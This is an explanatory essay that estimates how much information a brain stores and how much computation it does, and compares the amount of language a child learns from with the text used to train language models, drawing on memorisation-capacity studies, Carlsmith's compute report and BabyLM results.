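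Experiments give this idea some support. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits. Larger networks needed fewer presentations to memorise a string. Random strings have no patterns to discover, so this advantage can't have come from finding patterns better. Practice also helped, and after learning one set of strings, the largest single-layer network, with 57 million parameters, memorised some strings from a new set after a single presentation. At the measured storage rate of about half a bit per parameter, that network had room for nearly three times its training data. The brain's surplus is much larger, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but can't show that it accounts for a factor of 470,000.

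Several of these reasons could apply at once. Thousandfold redundancy against noise and thousandfold duplication for calculation would together more than account for the gap, although the same copies might serve both purposes.

### How much can a language model memorise?

Storage is easier to measure in an artificial network, because researchers can control everything it learns. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. These details carry about 47 bits per person. The researchers wrote biographies from them, trained networks of many sizes on the text, and used each network's accuracy to calculate the minimum it must have stored. Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1.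 When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, networks trained on each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text.

A year later, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher figure using data with no patterns. Each sequence had 64 tokens chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, or 11 bits per token, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained network gives a sequence probability p, someone who has the network needs only −log₂ p bits to record it. Subtracting that number from 704 gives the bits the network has memorised about the sequence. The team added sequences until the total memorised stopped rising, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters.

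Those networks used 16 bits to represent each parameter. Using 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used to store data. Training may not find the best possible parameters, so Morris and colleagues treat their measurements as minimums for what a network could hold.

Longer training can raise the figure. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the experiment by retraining all 2.2 million parameters of a small model. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also froze the model and trained only an adapter, which is a small set of added parameters. Most adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per added parameter.

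Other tests give lower numbers. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest network that could learn a set of random facts without error. For sets of 1,560 facts or more, these networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels, and Nguyen and colleagues measured between 0.5 and 1 for random strings. The capacity of a parameter therefore depends on what the network has to memorise, how accurately, and how long it trains. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of models from the facts they can recall, using 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a reasonable range for well-trained language models.

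### Can a machine store what a person knows more compactly?

Byrnes reached his original limit on what a brain stores by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that the model would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it held a hundred times more information than any one person about subjects such as vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects. A person would then need about 1 gigabyte for these subjects. He guessed that they take up about a tenth of the cortex, which gave him a limit of 10 gigabytes for the whole brain.

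The first guess holds up well, since 175 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each come to 79 gigabytes. The hundredfold difference between GPT-3 and a person has much less support. One reader objected that the argument assumes its conclusion by taking for granted that a 2022 language model already stored everything a person needs for language. Byrnes later raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes in response to Kim Peek's feats of memory, not to this objection.

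Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computing hardware, accepts that the brain probably holds far less information than its synapses could, but he objects that compactly stored information takes more computation to use. In a comment on the essay, he gives the example of storing a three-dimensional scene. A small neural network can hold the whole scene, but the computer must use every parameter to work out a single point. A large table takes more memory but lets the computer go almost straight to the entry it needs. Cannell believes the brain resembles the table and a language model resembles the small network. If so, a machine that stored a person's knowledge in 10 gigabytes might need far more computation than a brain to use it.

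Byrnes replied that the brain should then get much more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a token and learn from it, while the language areas of the brain use the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² in the 0.3 seconds it takes to have a thought. By those estimates, GPT-3 uses a tenth as much compute per token as the brain does per thought. Cannell estimated about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10¹¹ and 3 × 10¹² for the brain, which makes them roughly equal. The comparison can't settle the argument, because the estimates are so rough and there is no agreement on how many tokens a thought is worth.

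Experiments on language models show that the trade-off is weaker than Cannell suggests. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models with 32 sub-networks used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but stored only 1.3 times less information than ordinary models of the same total size. So a network can cut its computation about elevenfold and remain nearly as compact. This doesn't show that a machine could shrink the brain's storage a thousandfold without more computation, so Cannell could still be right about compression on that scale.

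### From bits to parameters

Dividing each brain estimate by the capacity of a parameter gives the size of a network that could memorise the same amount.

| Estimate | Bits | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer, what an adult remembers | 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Zheng and Meister, limit on lifetime learning | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Byrnes, original limit (10 gigabytes) | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
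| Byrnes, revised limit (100 gigabytes) | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |

GPT-3 has about 600 times as many parameters as the estimate in the first row and about 1/700 as many as the estimate in the last. Someone who knew only these two estimates could conclude either that GPT-3 was far larger than necessary or that it was far too small.

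The two capacities measure different things, so the last row doesn't show that a synapse is equivalent to slightly more than one parameter. The 3.6 bits are information that researchers put into a network and then recovered. The 4.7 bits describe how many different states a synapse can be in, which is more like the 16 bits a computer uses to represent a parameter. A network recovers only some of those 16 bits as memory, and a brain may likewise recover only some of each synapse's 4.7 bits.

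When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of trained networks to 8 bits, or 256 possible values, the networks still stored 2 bits per parameter. With 4 bits, or 16 values, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. A synapse with 24 to 26 distinguishable strengths falls between the two. If it also stored between 0.7 and 2 usable bits, the brain's synapses together would store as much as a network of roughly 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹³ parameters at 3.6 bits each. This is only a rough guide, because Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters after training, whereas a brain learns with coarse synapses from the start. A synapse therefore probably stores less than one parameter does, though nobody has measured how much less.

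### What a machine must store

The minimum storage needed to recite random digits follows from a general rule that a system needs at least N bits of memory to hold N incompressible bits. There are 2ᴺ possible strings of N bits, and a memory with fewer than N bits has fewer than 2ᴺ states. At least two strings would leave the memory in the same state, so the system could not reproduce both correctly. The proof makes no assumption about how the system works, so it applies to brains, disks and neural networks.

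"Incompressible" matters here because a system can regenerate anything that follows from a shorter description. If Landauer's billion bits are incompressible, a machine that keeps them all needs at least 125 megabytes, or 63 million 16-bit parameters. The table's figure of 3 × 10⁸ parameters is higher because it reflects what current training achieves, and better training could reduce it.

The floor is also a useful check on surprising claims about capacity. Basareh and colleagues found that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. Their largest set had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and the smallest network that learned it had only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which holds one such list for each token. If those parameters held all the facts, each would store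 about 150 bits, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. The rest of the information is stored in the embedding table, which contained 99% of the network's parameters. Counting all the parameters gives 2.2 bits per parameter.

Looking things up reduces the minimum amount of information the network must store, but not the minimum for the system as a whole. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fill 7 billion parameters at their rate of 2 bits per parameter. On a disk, 14 billion bits would take up 1.75 gigabytes. A network that could search the disk would need to store only the information it had to use without searching, including enough to form a good query and interpret the result.

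People may use their memories in a similar way. Byrnes imagines someone who sees a painting and doesn't connect it with a silly drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing. The person had the memory all along, but nothing had prompted them to recall it. If most knowledge goes unused like this until something prompts its recall, a machine could keep most of its knowledge in slower, cheaper storage. Like the person, it would miss relevant facts when nothing prompted it to search for them.

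A synapse count doesn't give a floor of this kind, because the proof starts from information that a system has to keep, and capacity doesn't show how much that is. If a computer stores every bit in three memory cells to guard against errors, counting its cells would overstate the memory the job needs by a factor of three. The brain's 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits may likewise include copies, half-formed hypotheses and unused capacity. To turn that number into a floor, someone would have to show that a task requires that much distinct information, or that no learner could do the task without the surplus.

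## How much computation does a brain do?

Synapses both store information and process signals, so a machine that does a brain's work needs both memory and processing speed. Researchers can only ask how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do the same tasks as a brain, because brains don't perform FLOP and no single number of FLOP/s is equivalent to what they do.

The early estimates were quick multiplications. In 1958 von Neumann assumed that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells receives 14 impressions a second, and got about 10¹¹ bits per second. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His later estimates range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹, and for the highest he assumed a thousand calculations each time a spike reaches a synapse. In 2020 Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, collected these estimates,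 consulted more than 30 experts, and sorted the approaches into four methods.

### Counting spikes

The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce what the brain does. Carlsmith concentrates on the signals that cells send each other, because events inside a cell matter to the rest of the brain only if they change those signals. He takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second. The number of spikes arriving at synapses every second is therefore between

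10¹⁴ × 0.1 = 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ × 1 = 10¹⁵.

Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second in each neuron, but the brain does not have enough energy to sustain that rate. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that even an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain uses.

Carlsmith then allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each spike at a synapse. One is enough if the spike only raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, since a computer can do that with a single addition. The higher figure covers more complicated effects. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for example, counts 40 FLOP for the way a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning. Multiplying the FLOP per spike by 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

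The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. A brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons, but a simulation may need to update each one a thousand or more times a second, even if the neuron fires only once in that time. The amount of computation this takes depends on how detailed the neuron model is.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
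| Izhikevich's simplified equations, updated every millisecond | 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, updated every tenth of a millisecond | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes how ions flow through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider it more detailed than necessary, so he uses it to set the top of his range, which is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

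Learning adds little to the total if the brain learns about as efficiently as artificial networks, whose usual training method roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. The brain also has about as many glia, or non-neuronal cells, as neurons. Even if modeling each glial cell took as much computation as modeling a neuron, the total would only about double.

A more important assumption is that the computer only has to update a synapse when a spike arrives. If it had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would need between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

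### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up from there. In 1988 Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that begins to process what we see. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the rest of the brain. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on edges and movement in one patch of the scene, ten times a second. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, so the whole retina needed

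10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second.

Hans Moravec estimated that the brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina and rounded this to 100,000. He multiplied this by his estimate of 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina to get 10¹⁴ for the brain.

The retina does more than Moravec allowed for. For example, it anticipates the path of moving objects and adapts to different levels of light. Neural networks that predict when the retina's output cells will fire need much more computation than Moravec estimated. Carlsmith puts it at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina. The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up by that range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain from Moravec's figure, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ from the network figures.

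Much of this gap may come from the choice of task. Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and movements in a scene, while the networks had to reproduce the firing of individual cells. If the rest of the brain needs only the edges and movements, the higher figures include a lot of unnecessary computation.

Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex. A network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. His middle estimate assumes that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex (between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain's neurons) and that a network would need 100 times more computation to do it as well as a person. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions give results as low as 10¹³ or as high as 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

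He calls these inputs "very made-up" and doubts that the fraction of the cortex doing the task is well defined. He compares estimating it to asking how much of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. The calculation still provides a weak check on the mechanistic range, because only extreme guesses push the answer far above 10¹⁷.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The limit method relies on a principle named after Rolf Landauer, a physicist, who should not be confused with Thomas Landauer, the psychologist who measured memory. A stored bit may be 0 or 1, but after a computer erases it, it is 0 in either case. Two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total disorder of the computer and its surroundings fall, so the computer must make up the difference by releasing heat. The minimum is

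kT ln 2 per bit,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. On its 20 watts, a brain can therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one, so with 8-bit numbers it erases at least eight bits. An ideal computer using as much power as the brain could therefore do about 10²¹ FLOPs per second. Current designs for multiplier circuits erase about 500 bits per multiplication, which would reduce the limit to 10¹⁹.

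None of this proves that 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, because the brain may do useful work without erasing bits. For example, a multiplication that keeps one of its inputs can be run backwards, so it doesn't have to erase anything. In theory, a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps.

Carlsmith puts more trust in the observation that the brain's machinery wastes energy. A typical spike in the cortex releases between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ times kT, so the brain is unlikely to compute using almost no energy. The brain gets its energy by splitting ATP molecules, at most about 2 × 10²⁰ per second. Christiano was very confident that a brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the ceiling below 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This ceiling is based on an expert's judgement about how efficiently cells compute and is not a physical limit.

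### Communication, and Carlsmith's conclusions

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. The V100, a graphics chip from 2017, moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If the chip matches the brain at communication, it may also match it at computation, in which case the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does.

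AI Impacts, a research group, instead used the ratio of communication to computation in eight supercomputers and estimated 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives neither figure much weight. Comparing memory would also favour the brain, since storing one byte per synapse would take thousands of V100s.

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. He finds the reasons to expect a lower requirement stronger than those to expect a higher one. Ten V100 GPUs, at about $10,000 each in 2020, would supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but he warns that having the hardware does not mean human-level AI is near.

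### How complicated is one neuron?

Some of the best evidence for a higher requirement comes from attempts to imitate single neurons. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to predict the output of a detailed computer simulation of one cortical neuron, and they needed seven layers of 128 units each. Carlsmith calculates that this network does about ten million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The paper's published version, from 2021, put the necessary depth at five to eight layers.

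The complexity came mainly from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the neuron's voltage. Without their contribution to the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

The result is hard to accept as a measure of what the brain does. An ideal computer running on the brain's power supply could perform only about half that many ordinary 8-bit FLOP per second, so a neuron can't be doing the network's arithmetic step by step. It must reach the same output by a physical process that uses less energy. Carlsmith also points out that needing a large network to predict a neuron doesn't mean the neuron can do everything the network can, just as a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it.

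He expected a more thorough search to find smaller networks, and in 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues imitated the same simulated neuron with a model of fewer than 10,000 parameters. They did this by giving the model slowly fading memories like those of a real cell. If the model uses each parameter about once per millisecond, it needs roughly 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10¹⁸ for the brain. The better choice of model cut the estimate about a thousandfold, but the new estimate is still twenty times the top of the mechanistic range. Both teams were also trying to predict spikes to the millisecond, and nobody has shown that the brain needs such precision everywhere.

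### The pocket calculator

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues for a lower figure. Byrnes thinks the brain has at most 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses per second, and he allows one FLOP for each. He regards the resulting 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as more than enough.

Byrnes expects the true requirement to be lower still, and uses the example of a pocket calculator to explain why. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly on its processor, or it can simulate the calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as the chip multiplies them. The answer is the same, but the simulation is slower by orders of magnitude. Estimates based on synapses and spikes resemble the simulation, because they estimate the computation needed to copy the brain's parts. A programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly. Byrnes guesses that this would reduce the computation by a factor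 of perhaps 100, and admits that he offers no justification for the number.

Carlsmith uses a V100 chip to show how counting a system's parts can overestimate the computation needed to match it. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

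The brain estimate may be much less wrong than the calculator estimate, since a synapse may do more useful work than a transistor. Using less computation also requires knowing what the device is calculating. Engineers know this about a calculator, but biologists are far from knowing it about even very simple brains. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. In 2020, no simulation yet behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations, and Carlsmith did not think a lack of FLOP/s was the main obstacle.

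Estimates of how much computation human-level AI needs vary widely. In January 2023, Byrnes was 75% confident that a single gaming computer with the best graphics card then on sale could run a human-level AI at human speed, once people had spent a few years improving the algorithm. The median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is 3,000 times the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that Byrnes considered more than enough.

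### Is the brain close to the limits of physics?

Jacob Cannell disagrees that machines will eventually need much less than a brain. His 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is already near the physical limits for a computer of its kind. Rolf Landauer's minimum leaves out two energy requirements. Erasing bits reliably despite the random motion of heat takes well over kT ln 2 per bit, and moving signals from place to place also takes energy. The brain contains an enormous amount of wiring, so Cannell thinks much of its energy use would be unavoidable in any similar computer.

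Yudkowsky replied that a neuron moves thousands of ions and transmitter molecules to pass on a single spike, and that this process can't be near the limit. By Carlsmith's figures, a brain that does the work of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts uses about seven million times as much energy per FLOP as the minimum for erasing one bit. A V100 uses about a billion times the minimum, so the brain would be some 150 times more efficient than the chip. If we allow for the 500 bits that a digital multiplication erases, the brain's figure falls to about 13,000 times the minimum. Cannell and his critics disagree about how much of this remaining gap is unavoidable.

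Even if Cannell is right about how many operations a computer can get from a joule, the brain's FLOP/s would not be a minimum for machines, because his argument doesn't show how many operations a task needs. A brain could use as little energy per operation as physics allows and still perform far more operations than necessary, as human chess players appear to do. A data centre also doesn't have to run on 20 watts, so a machine that used energy less efficiently than a brain could still outperform it.

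### A language model for comparison

Language models allow a more direct test, at least for tasks that involve text. Developers seldom publish the sizes of the strongest models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about DeepSeek-V3, a December 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken, to estimate its computation. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Each parameter used requires one multiplication and one addition, so the model needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, plus a smaller amount for referring back to earlier text. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its service typically produced 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, so one conversation takes about 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

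This is about 1/650 of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough, and it is below his mechanistic range. The model also writes several times faster than people talk. So a machine needs far less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to write fluent text at human speed, though a brain does much else while a person writes.

For harder work, the total computation matters more than the speed. One task Carlsmith had in mind was to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write a program that solves it. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an hour of computation is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, enough for DeepSeek-V3 to produce about 49 million tokens. If the program is 10,000 tokens long, the model could write nearly 5,000 drafts of it.

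When a model fails at such a task despite that allowance, it may need more computation for each token. At DeepSeek-V3's speed, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to run a model that used 24 trillion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. The other possibility is that the failing model's training didn't teach it what it needs, in which case running it on a larger computer would not help. We can't tell from the brain's FLOP/s which explanation is right, although forecasters went on to use the same figures to predict how much computation training would take.

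## How much language does a person learn from?

Developers now train models on far more text than anyone could read. Oh and Linzen (2025) report in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion words. Someone reading three words a second for sixteen hours a day would need nearly 240,000 years to finish. Children learn to talk from something like 100 million words. Whether machines could manage with a tiny fraction of the text they use now depends on how accurate that count is and whether the child and the model end up with the same skills.

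### Counting words at home

Between 2006 and 2009, 329 families in the Denver area recorded whole days in the lives of their young children. Each child, aged between two months and four years, carried a small recorder in a front pocket. Software then estimated how many words adults had spoken close enough for the recorder to pick up clearly. The count includes talk between adults as well as talk to the child, but leaves out television and moments when people spoke over each other. After the first few months of life, the average was about 12,600 words in a twelve-hour day, and it did not rise as the children grew older. If that rate lasted until a child turned thirteen, the total would be

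12,600 × 365 × 13 ≈ 60 million words.

Other recordings give higher figures. In one group of two- to four-year-olds, the average was about 18,000 words a day, or 85 million by age thirteen, and families ranged from about 3,200 to 45,500 words a day. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* reviews studies whose averages run from 972 to 2,729 words an hour. At twelve hours a day, those rates would add up to 55 to 155 million words by age thirteen. These totals extrapolate to a whole childhood from recordings of a few years, and they leave out books and other children's talk. A reasonable round figure is 100 million words by thirteen, within a range of 50 to 200 million.

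Most published estimates are close to this. Oh and Linzen put the total at no more than 100 million words by age twelve, and *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) gives 10 to 100 million by adolescence. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the Denver recordings to between 100 million and a billion by thirteen. The top of that range is implausible because a child would have to hear 210,000 words a day, which is more than 23 hours of talk at 150 words a minute.

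In later years, reading for an hour a day at three words a second adds about 4 million words a year. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, cite an estimate of 350 million words by college age, or about 48,000 words a day from birth to age twenty. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes 2,000 words an hour and gets about 200 million by adulthood. He estimates that today's leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

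| Words a person has taken in | Ratio for 15 trillion tokens | Ratio for 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million (age 13, low) | 300,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 100 million (age 13, middle) | 150,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 200 million (age 13, high, or Patel's adult) | 75,000 | 500,000 |
| 350 million (college age) | 43,000 | 290,000 |

The table treats a token as a word. The error this introduces is much smaller than the uncertainty about how many words people hear.

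### Learning words from other words

A decade after Thomas Landauer estimated the size of human memory, he and Susan Dumais asked in *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (1997) how schoolchildren add around ten words a day to their vocabulary. Children read only a few thousand words a day, and few of the new ones come with an explanation. Experiments that tested children on unfamiliar words they had just read found too little learning to account for this growth.

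Landauer and Dumais proposed that a passage also teaches readers about words that are not in it. Learning more about how people use "harbour" and "sail" better prepares a reader to understand "schooner". They tested the idea with a program called latent semantic analysis, which builds a table of how often each word appears in each passage, then compresses it to about 300 numbers per word. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, even if they never appear together.

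The program learned from 4.6 million words of an encyclopedia and then answered 80 synonym questions from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. For each question, it chose the word, out of four, whose numbers were most like the target word's. It got 64% right, about the same as the average applicant to American colleges from a non-English-speaking country. Guessing would have gotten 25%. Landauer and Dumais calculated that about three-quarters of the vocabulary the program gained from a new passage was words that did not appear in it.

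The encyclopedia text contained less than a twentieth as much language as a thirteen-year-old has heard, so a modest grasp of word meanings takes relatively little text. But the program ignored word order and could not produce a sentence, so its score doesn't show how much text it takes to learn to do either.

### Training models on a child's share of words

Since 2023, the annual BabyLM Challenge has tested how well modern neural networks learn from human-sized amounts of text. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a training text made up mostly of transcribed speech, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. One of the main tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". The model gets a pair right if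 it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing earns 50%.

The first round showed that this much text is enough to learn a good deal of grammar. Wilcox et al. (2025) report that the models learned robust generalisations about language, though not in a way that resembles how children learn, and that the best of them beat leading large language models on grammar. In the second round, entries that used more computation tended to score higher, and one way to use more is to train on the same text repeatedly. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that the rules have limited models to about ten passes through the text since 2025, because children don't encounter every sentence hundreds of times.

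Entrants have gained most by changing the network's design and what it learns to predict. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its training procedure adjusted which words to hide as it learned. That year, no entry that added pictures beat the organisers' baseline models.

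The fourth round, in 2026, added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best grammar score in any of the three languages on 6 May was 80.75%, on the English BLiMP. Individual people agree with BLiMP's answers about 89% of the time, so the best English model was about four-fifths of the way from guessing to human performance. The paper also describes a French model that scored 85.97% on a similar test of Quebec French.

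These models do far less computation than a child's brain. A network with 125 million parameters that reads a billion words, counting repeats, takes about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, at roughly six FLOP per parameter per word. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does that much in twelve and a half minutes. A child may therefore learn more from each word partly because the brain does more computation per word.

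Children also get a response when they talk. Mayer Martins and colleagues imitated this by having a small model write stories, which a larger model rated for readability, coherence and creativity. The small model had already been trained on 90 million words. After 331,200 stories, which added one million words of input, its stories got higher ratings than those of a model trained on 500 million words without feedback, though its grammar scores hardly changed. But the ratings came from the same larger model that had guided the training, a version of Llama 3, which had itself been trained on trillions of words.

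Much of the text in the BabyLM contest is written, but Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used only conversations from children's homes. Twenty English-speaking families had recorded video from the child's point of view, and the transcripts came to 2.8 million tokens. They trained GPT-2 small, a network with 124 million parameters, on each family's transcripts separately and on all of them together. They then tested each trained model on grammar, using a test much like BLiMP, and on world knowledge, using a test of which of two continuations is more plausible in a given situation. Guessing earns 50% on both tests.

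| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.2% |
| One family (largest) | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.1% |
| All twenty families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.1% |

Models trained on more text scored better on grammar, but their world knowledge stayed at the level of guessing. Grammar scores did not depend only on the amount of text. Training on 258,000 tokens from one family produced a score of 59.5%, while training on 570,000 tokens from another produced 56.0%, although scores for the same family varied by two or three points between training runs.

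The twenty families together provided only about as many words as an average Denver child hears in seven and a half months, so the failure on world knowledge doesn't show that thirteen years of conversation would be too little. Feng and colleagues also trained networks on up to 200 million words of dialogue that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written for imaginary children. Scores then rose on every test, including world knowledge, by about the same amount each time the text doubled. But GPT-4 had been trained on much more text, and its dialogues could include some of what it had learned, so they are probably more informative than real ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that children may need books and experiences outside the home to learn about the wider world.

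### Is the gap really a million to one?

Patel argues that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than today's models, meaning they need that much less data to reach the same level of skill. Besides the word counts, he cites driving, which a teenager can learn in about 20 hours. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's sixteen years of experience moving around. He doubts that models have become much better at learning from each piece of data in recent years, and thinks they have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data.

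Dividing a language model's word count by a person's measures sample efficiency only if both reach the same level of skill, and they don't. On grammar, networks come fairly close to people when trained on about as many words as a child hears, so the gap there is far smaller than a factor of a million. A large language model has also learned much more than any thirteen-year-old, which required some of its extra text.

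At about five bits per word, the 100 million words a child hears carry at most 500 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks hold nearly 14 billion bits of knowledge. A learner that had to get all of that knowledge from text would need at least 2.8 billion words, or 28 times what a child hears. This lower bound comes from the task, so it applies however well the learner learns. Llama 3 used 15 trillion words, about 5,000 times this minimum.

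Repetition may account for much of the rest. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored two bits per parameter only after training on each fact 1,000 times. Repeating 2.8 billion words 1,000 times would make 2.8 trillion words. People don't need 1,000 reminders of most facts, so networks that did would be less efficient learners. But Oh and Linzen point out that large models can sometimes memorise a passage after a few exposures.

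Patel has a better argument that doesn't depend on totals. Someone with a general education doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. According to Patel, a model already trained on trillions of words still needs examples from at least hundreds of human experts for each new skill, and developers have it attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. This comparison is fairer because the person and the model both start with broad knowledge and learn the same thing.

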